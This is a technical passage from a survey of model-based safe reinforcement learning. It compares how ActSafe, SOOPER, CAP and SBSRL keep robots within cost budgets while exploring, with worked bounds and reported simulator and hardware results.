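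The image-based tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, in which a robot had a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Training lasted 5 million steps, of which the unsafe warm-up was 4 per cent. The policy had about 750,000 parameters, far more than safe Bayesian optimisation could handle. ActSafe violated the budget much less than LAMBDA and two other safe learning methods on every task, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

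To test whether the barrier was responsible for keeping costs within the limit, As and colleagues replaced it with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept everything else the same. This version exceeded the limit during learning, despite having the same warm-up data. The barrier version stayed within the limit but earned slightly less reward.

Seeking uncertainty mattered most when rewards were rare. On three navigation tasks with the intermediate rewards removed, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the budget just once. On a sparse version of the cart-and-pole task, only ActSafe and a method that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward learned anything useful, and ActSafe did better. The limit also helped on this task, probably because it left ActSafe a smaller region to explore. ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough after a million steps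 of exploration, while OPAX, which could go anywhere, needed 1.25 million.

In another experiment, the agent trained in a simulator for 300,000 steps instead of using the warm-up, then moved to a version of the task with different motors and floor friction. It adapted safely with the barrier and pessimism, but agents without them sometimes exceeded the budget. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward.

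### Do the proofs still count?

Vignola and colleagues object that the practical versions of such algorithms lose their theoretical guarantees. This is plainly true of ActSafe, whose theorem assumes a calibrated model, an exact maximum over that model's plausible set and a safe starting policy. The image-based version has none of these, and even the Gaussian process version replaces the maximum with a few random runs.

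The ActSafe paper presents its theory as a source of three design rules: seek uncertainty, judge cost pessimistically, and choose only among policies that pass that cost test. Its experiments support each rule. Removing pessimism made exploration unsafe, and removing the search for uncertainty left the agent with poor policies. These results are a good reason to prefer ActSafe to an algorithm designed without such a theory, but they are evidence about average behaviour in simulators. The theorem gives no number that applies to the program actually running, and the paper does not claim that it does, so an engineer cannot use it to tell whether a particular machine will stay within its budget. That depends on whether the tuned penalty is at least as large as the cost increase that the worst plausible model would cause, which ActSafe does not check.

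## Replacing the worst case with penalties or sampled models

A planner that searches for the worst η can miss it and then accept an unsafe policy. Two algorithms avoid this search. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL; Wendl et al., January 2026) plans in the mean model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning; Vignola et al., May 2026) draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to stay within the budget in all of them.

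### Adding uncertainty to the cost

SOOPER replaces the cost of each step with

c(s, a) + λ·‖σ(s, a)‖

where λ is now a penalty weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The planner simulates the policy in the mean model, s′ = μ(s, a) + ω, and adds up the penalised costs with a discount factor γ. If λ is large enough, the total is never below the pessimistic cost, so a policy whose total is within the budget is safe as long as the model is calibrated. The total is also an ordinary expected return in a single simulated system, so a standard critic can learn it.

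ActSafe's image-based version already used such a penalty, with a weight its designers tuned. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove that a particular weight is sufficient. They hold the policy fixed and compare the mean model with any plausible model f̃. Let V(s) be the policy's discounted cost from state s under f̃.

1. Start a run in the mean model. At each step t, compare the next state under μ with the one that f̃ would have produced from the same state and action. The difference between the two cost returns is the expected sum, over the run, of γ^(t+1) times the difference in the average V of these two next states.
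2. Because f̃ lies in the band, the two predictions are at most β·‖σ‖ apart. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w blurs both of them, and the more the two blurred predictions overlap, the less the average of V can differ. The difference is at most β·‖σ‖/σ_w times the largest possible V.
3. If no step costs more than C_max, V is at most C_max/(1 − γ). A weight of λ = C_max·(γ/(1 − γ))·β/σ_w therefore covers the difference at every step.

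The bound holds for every plausible f̃, including the worst one, and nobody has to find out which one that is. SOOPER's theorem states a somewhat larger weight:

λ = C̄·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √p)·β/σ_w

Here p is the number of state components, and C̄ is the larger of C_max and the bound on the kernel's value k(z, z).

### Why the proven weight is too large to use

With one state component, C̄ = 1, γ = 0.9, β = 2 and noise of σ_w = 0.1, λ = 1 × 9 × 2 × 2/0.1 = 360. Where σ = 0.1, the penalty adds 36 to the cost of a single step, but the true discounted cost of a whole run is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

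Suppose the budget is 1 and the policy incurs no cost in the mean model. If σ is the same throughout the run, the penalties add up to 3,600·σ, so the planner can certify the policy only if σ is below 0.00028. The half-width of the band, β·σ, would then have to be at most about 1/180 of the noise.

A sharper proof would reduce the penalty, but not by enough. Vignola and colleagues prove a similar bound without the factor 1 + √p, and using it would halve λ to 180. Using the exact overlap of the two Gaussians would reduce the penalty further, to 6.1 per step at σ = 0.1. But two such steps would still add up to more than 10, the highest true cost a run can have.

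The weight is this large because the proof covers costs that change abruptly. A tiny error might push the car off a cliff, so the proof assumes that any difference between next states could lead to the maximum cost. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance under every plausible model, the same argument gives λ = γ·L·β, and the resulting bound can be exact. In the cart example, the cost is the final position, so L = 1 and, without discounting, λ = 2. Two full pushes end at 2.0 in the mean model, and each push adds a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 2.4. This equals the pessimistic cost that the search for η found.

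The proven weight also grows as the noise shrinks. It rises to 3,600 at σ_w = 0.01, and without noise the formula gives no finite weight, because next-state distributions that differ even slightly no longer overlap. Searching for η avoids this problem.

A penalty also causes false refusals, as the band does. On the cart's round trip, the real errors from the two pushes cancel, but the penalties add up because a penalty is never negative.

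### Adjusting the weight from real costs

Ma, Shen and colleagues, in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with an oversized penalty in 2022. Their method, CAP, also plans in a learned model with a penalised cost. For a problem with S states and A actions, the penalty is γ times the largest possible cost-to-go, multiplied by

u(s, a) = √( S/(8·v(s, a)) · ln(4·K·S·A/δ) )

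where v(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and K is the number of training episodes. With this penalty, every policy that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality, throughout training, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a grid with 100 states and four actions, with K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the agent must visit each state-action pair about 190 times for u to fall to 1 and about 18,700 times for it to fall to 0.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised problem may have no solution.

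CAP therefore uses a simpler penalty in practice, κ/√v(s, a), and adjusts κ after every episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α·(observed cost − d))

where α is a learning rate. An episode that costs more than the budget makes the agent more cautious, and a cheaper one makes it less so. In a gridworld, CAP reached a nearly optimal policy without any violation during training. Versions without the full method either settled on worse policies or violated the limit often. In tasks with continuous states or camera images, CAP had substantially fewer unsafe episodes than model-free methods.

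The adjustment drops the requirement that every episode be safe. While κ is positive, it stops drifting only when the average observed cost equals the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, a crash has a cost of 10 and any other episode has a cost of 0. One crash raises κ by 9α and nine safe episodes lower it by the same amount, so training could settle at about one crash per ten episodes.

The larger version of CAP has a separate weakness when it works from state measurements, because its penalty does not include the disagreement between the networks in its ensemble. The penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, which in such an ensemble describes noise. The version that works from images does use the disagreement.

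SOOPER's experiments also use ensembles, for which no valid β is available, so the designer has to choose the weight λ. Wendl and colleagues varied it on a cart-pole swing-up task. Larger values kept the agent within the budget more consistently and reduced its reward only slightly. Unlike CAP, SOOPER does not have to exceed the budget before the need for more caution can be detected, but its planner does not indicate when λ is too small.

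### How SOOPER spends its budget

SOOPER starts with a prior policy that is safe under every model in the initial set. From its penalised costs, the agent learns a critic Q(s, a), an upper bound on the cost of taking action a now and following the prior policy from then on. A second policy, the main one, pursues the reward. During a real run, the agent keeps account of the cost so far:

```
given: a main policy, a prior policy, the penalised cost Q
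       of the prior policy, a discount factor γ and a budget d

spent ← 0
at each step t of the real run:
    observe the state s
    a ← the main policy's action in s
    if spent + γᵗ·Q(s, a) ≥ d:
        let the prior policy act for the rest of the run
    otherwise:
        execute a
        spent ← spent + γᵗ·c(s, a)
```

For example, without discounting, an agent with a budget of 1 may already have used 0.3. If the proposed action has Q = 0.6, the total is 0.9 and the main policy may act. If that step incurs no cost and the next proposed action has Q = 0.75, the total is 1.05, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over.

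The agent stays within the budget d because it takes a proposed action only if the cost so far, the cost of that action and the expected cost of following the prior policy afterwards add up to less than d. If the next proposal fails this test, the agent hands control to the prior policy, and the expected total is still below d. If the main policy keeps control to the end, the accumulated cost stays below d throughout. Wendl and colleagues prove that the budget holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the model is calibrated and λ has the value given in the theorem.

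The 2022 safety filter allowed the main policy to take the same small risk again at every step. SOOPER subtracts the risk already taken from the budget, so the risks of separate actions cannot exceed it in total. However, once the prior policy takes over, it stays in control until the run ends, so a single doubtful proposal near the start can exclude the main policy from almost the whole run.

### Planning without a constraint

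The main policy still has to learn not to trigger the hand-over. SOOPER trains it in the mean model, on simulated runs that end wherever the test would fail. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a lower bound on what the prior policy would earn from there. If that bound is 4 and the main policy could earn 10 by taking a slightly wider turn that passes the test, it learns to take that turn.

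This problem has no constraint. The budget appears only in the rule that ends a run, so a standard planner can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier or an opponent. That rule depends on how much of the budget the agent has used, which the state does not normally include. If the policy cannot observe this number, the endings may be somewhat unpredictable from its inputs. The final reward is also a minimum over the plausible set, which a practical program has to approximate.

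To explore, SOOPER adds a multiple of ‖σ‖ to the reward of each simulated step. Like ActSafe's first stage, this draws the agent to places where data could make new policies affordable. Because SOOPER also pursues the reward from the start, Wendl and colleagues can bound its total regret over N episodes. The bound grows like

Γ^(7/2)·√N

where Γ is the maximum information gain for about N·log N observations. For smooth kernels, the average loss per episode therefore approaches zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy at the end and allows arbitrarily poor rewards while the agent explores.

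The constants are again far from practical. The proof requires data about the best policy's actions, which the agent may not yet be allowed to take. These data come from the prior policy, which must choose its actions with some randomness. If σ_a is the standard deviation of this randomness and D is the largest distance between two actions, the exploration bonus contains the factor exp(D²/(2·σ_a²)). For actions between −1 and 1, this factor is about 3,000 with σ_a = 0.5 and about 10^87 with σ_a = 0.1. The constant is reasonable if the prior policy is very random, but the prior policy must also be safe.

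The regret bound also assumes that the prior policy's cost from any state is no higher than the best policy's. If this is false, the agent may never be able to follow the best policy, because the prior policy could not take over in time to stay within the budget. SOOPER then approaches the best policy among those that always leave enough of the budget for the prior policy.

### How SOOPER performed

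Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior policies. SAILR also switches to a backup policy and learns from these interventions. The other two, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, are constrained planners that do not guarantee safety during learning. In five simulated tasks, the prior policies came from simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test system. Over five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the budget.

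In another test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions of a robot navigating around obstacles. SOOPER stayed safe and outperformed all the other methods. It also learned to swing up a pole from 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images while keeping the cart within its permitted range, although it relied on a pretrained image encoder.

The hardware test used the remote-controlled car and the tyre obstacles, with control decisions 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of this policy, and it satisfied the constraint throughout in all five repetitions.

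Some follow-up tests show which parts of SOOPER matter. When simulated runs no longer ended at the hand-over to the prior policy, the agent could not learn that it was triggering that policy, and it did not reach the best safe performance. When runs did end there, it used the prior policy less and less. Another test halved the size of the goal a robot had to reach. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. An agent that started from the old main policy, with only emergency braking to fall back on, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

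SOOPER also stayed safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, which breaks the theorem's assumption of additive Gaussian noise. These results support the algorithm's design, but they provide little evidence about the formula for λ, since the experiments do not depend on it.

### Drawing whole models

SBSRL keeps the worst case but takes it over a finite set of sampled models. The agent draws M functions f̃¹, …, f̃ᴹ from the Gaussian process, simulates each policy in all of them, and accepts the policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in every simulation. The simulations can run in parallel, and because the models are fixed, the method doesn't need to train an opponent.

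A program cannot store an arbitrary function over continuous states, but it needs the function's values only at the inputs that simulated runs visit. It can draw these values one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier draws as if they were noise-free data. A faster alternative approximates each function with a finite formula that the program can evaluate anywhere.

Each draw is a single consistent function. If the kernel encodes that a motor has the same strength in both directions, every draw has this property and predicts that the cart returns to its start after a round trip. SBSRL can therefore accept the round trip that the band rules out.

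After each episode, SBSRL clips each of its M functions to the current band, lowering values above the band to its upper edge and raising values below the band to its lower edge. If the band contains the true dynamics f, clipping never moves a function further from f, so the agent can keep the same M functions throughout learning.

Sampling can fail because the true model may be worse than any in the sample. Suppose the agent draws three strengths for the cart's motor, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.1, and wants to make two equal pushes without passing the wall at position 2. The strongest sample limits each push to 1/1.1 = 0.91. If the true strength is 1.2, the cart ends at 2 × 1.2 × 0.91 = 2.18, beyond the wall. A search for η over the full band from 0.8 to 1.2 would have limited each push to 0.83.

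### How many samples make a guarantee

Vignola and colleagues take f to be fixed and ask how many draws the agent needs so that at least one lies within ζ of f at every input. The answer, which they adapt from earlier work on predictive control, has four steps:

1. For a single state component, let e^(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a random draw stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. The function φ grows as ζ shrinks.
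2. The true dynamics differ from the prior mean by a function with norm at most B. Staying close to f can therefore be less likely, by a factor of at most e^(−B²/2).
3. All p components have to be close at the same time. A single draw achieves this with probability at least q = exp(−p·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).
4. All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − q)^M. This is at most δ if M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

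With B = 1, φ = 3, δ = 0.05 and one state component, M must be at least 98. The minimum rises to about 3.6 million with four components and about 2 × 10²⁶ with the 17 components of Half-Cheetah. It also depends on the prior knowledge. With one component, raising B from 1 to 3 increases the minimum from 98 to about 5,400.

Even the closest draw differs slightly from f, so SBSRL lowers the budget from d to d − Δ_ζ, where

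Δ_ζ = ζ·√p·H²·C_max/σ_w

This comes from the same comparison of overlapping Gaussians as SOOPER's penalty. It covers the largest possible difference between the policy's cost in that draw and its true cost. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the model is calibrated and one of the draws is close enough, so every policy that passes the test is safe.

The reduction has to be smaller than the margin Δ by which the initial policy stays within the budget, because otherwise that policy might fail the test. In the wall example, a reduction of 0.17 would have been enough to limit the pushes to 0.83. But the theorem usually requires a tiny ζ. With one state component, H = 50, C_max = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, ζ has to be below eight millionths. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a draw comes that close to its mean at a single chosen input is only about six millionths.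 So φ is at least 12, rather than the 3 used earlier, and M is at least 770,000 even with B = 1.

Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Their experiments use 30 draws from a Gaussian process, or five neural networks. If the true model were one more draw from the same distribution, a given policy would do worse under it than under all 30 samples about once in 31 cases, and worse than under all five networks about once in six. These probabilities are high compared with the usual values of δ, and they rise if the planner chooses the policy to suit the sampled models.

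### Exploration as a constraint

SBSRL does not add an exploration bonus to the reward. In every episode it solves

maximise J(π, μ) over policies π

subject to C(π, f̃ᵐ) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for m = 1, …, M

and E[ sum of ‖σ(s, π(s))‖ over the run ] ≥ e

where the last expectation uses the mean model and e is a threshold for how much the agent must expect to learn. If the policy with the highest reward already passes through enough uncertain states, the exploration constraint has no effect. An agent with a bonus keeps paying for novelty at a fixed exchange rate, and a designer has to find that rate.

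In the earlier example, the car earned 5 on a dry lane and never learned how well a wet lane gripped. With the threshold, driving on the dry lane no longer qualifies once the car knows that lane well. The car then has to choose the most rewarding safe policy from which it can still learn, such as driving slowly on the wet lane.

Eventually no safe policy reaches the threshold, and the agent stops exploring. At that point every safe policy runs through well-known states, so the model predicts the reward and cost of all of them accurately. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the theorem sets the threshold to

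e = ε·σ_w/(2·G·H·β)

where G is the largest reward or cost of a single step. With ε = 0.1, σ_w = 0.1, G = 1, H = 50 and β = 7.5, the whole run may contain only about 0.000013 of total uncertainty when the agent stops.

The theorem guarantees that SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes, which grows with the cube of the information gain and with 1/ε². The final policy is within ε of the best policy that the agent can reach from the initial ones by gradual changes while staying within a slightly reduced budget. In the experiments, Vignola and colleagues chose e by hand and kept it constant. When e was too large, no policy could satisfy it, so the agent soon stopped exploring and pursued only the reward. A very small e made learning slower.

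### How SBSRL performed

In the pendulum and cart tests with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward. On the pendulum it learned a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored without regard to reward for the first three or five episodes.

However, the main experiments drew an independent error from the Gaussian process at each simulated step, as ActSafe's planner does, instead of drawing whole functions. Vignola and colleagues chose this method for a fair comparison and state that their theory does not cover it. Independent errors partly cancel over a run. Suppose the strength of the cart's motor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After twenty full pushes with a new error each time, the furthest of 30 runs ends at about 20.9 on average. If the program instead draws one strength per run and clips it to the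 band, the furthest ends at about 23.7, close to the worst case of 24.

The choice made little difference in the two tasks. In a separate comparison, whole functions from the prior gave average returns of −190.3 on the pendulum and −274.8 on the cart, while independent errors gave −185.5 and −274.8. Neither method led to violations. The only violations came from a version that drew new functions after every episode. On the cart task, its largest excess over the budget of 1.5 averaged 0.025. Both systems are small, and the methods might differ more on a longer or more sensitive task.

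The planner also treated the constraints as fixed penalties in the objective, so it could in principle have chosen a plan that slightly violated them if the reward was high enough. A solver that adjusted the penalties would enforce the constraints more tightly but take longer.

For larger systems, SBSRL uses five neural networks in place of the sampled functions. A cost critic takes the network's index as an extra input so that it can estimate the cost under each network, and an augmented Lagrangian enforces the cost limit for all five. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic and say the theorems do not apply to it. Like HAMBO's committed version, it covers only five models.

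SBSRL's developers compared it in simulation with SOOPER and with MBPO, a standard model-based method without pessimism. All three methods started from the same offline data. SBSRL ran 25 times on each task, using five initial models with five random seeds per model. MBPO exceeded the budget in some tasks. SBSRL stayed within it in all episodes and earned more reward than the other safe methods. This is some evidence for sampling, though it comes from the method's own developers, several of whom also worked on SOOPER.

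On the real car, the researchers first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but slow policy. The car's state has seven components, but because of motor and camera delays, they also had to include recent measurements and actions, for a total of 45 inputs. The cost budget was 15, enough to allow light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and kept the cost within the budget.

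### Choosing a method

The form of the uncertainty helps decide which method to use. If a few constant quantities such as friction or mass are unknown, sampled models are attractive, because each sample is a physically consistent system and a modest number can cover the possibilities. If errors may differ from place to place, the band describes them better, and the choice is between a search for η and a penalty. The search gives sharper answers when there are few state variables and little noise. A penalty is easiest to add to an existing program with large neural networks, particularly if a safe prior policy is available.

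An engineer can also train a policy with a tuned λ or a small sample of models, then search for an η that makes the policy exceed the budget. If the search finds one, λ was too small or the sample missed a dangerous model.

| | Search for η | Penalty λ·‖σ‖ | M sampled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Safe with probability 1 − δ if the model is calibrated and the search finds the true maximum | Safe with probability 1 − δ if the model is calibrated and λ has its proven value | Safe with probability 1 − 2δ if M and the budget reduction have their proven values |
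| What voids it in practice | A missed maximum | A smaller, tuned λ | Too few samples, or neural networks in place of drawn functions |
| Conservatism | Refuses some safe policies because the band ignores correlations | Proven λ refuses almost everything; a tuned λ can err either way | Keeps correlations; may be too lenient with few samples |
| Computation | A second policy to train, and alternating training if π also changes | One simulated system and a standard critic | M simulated systems, which can run in parallel |
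| Effect of low noise | None on the bound | Proven λ grows without limit | Budget reduction grows, so M has to grow |
| Settings to tune | β, and the effort spent on the search | λ and the exploration bonus | M, the budget reduction and the exploration threshold |
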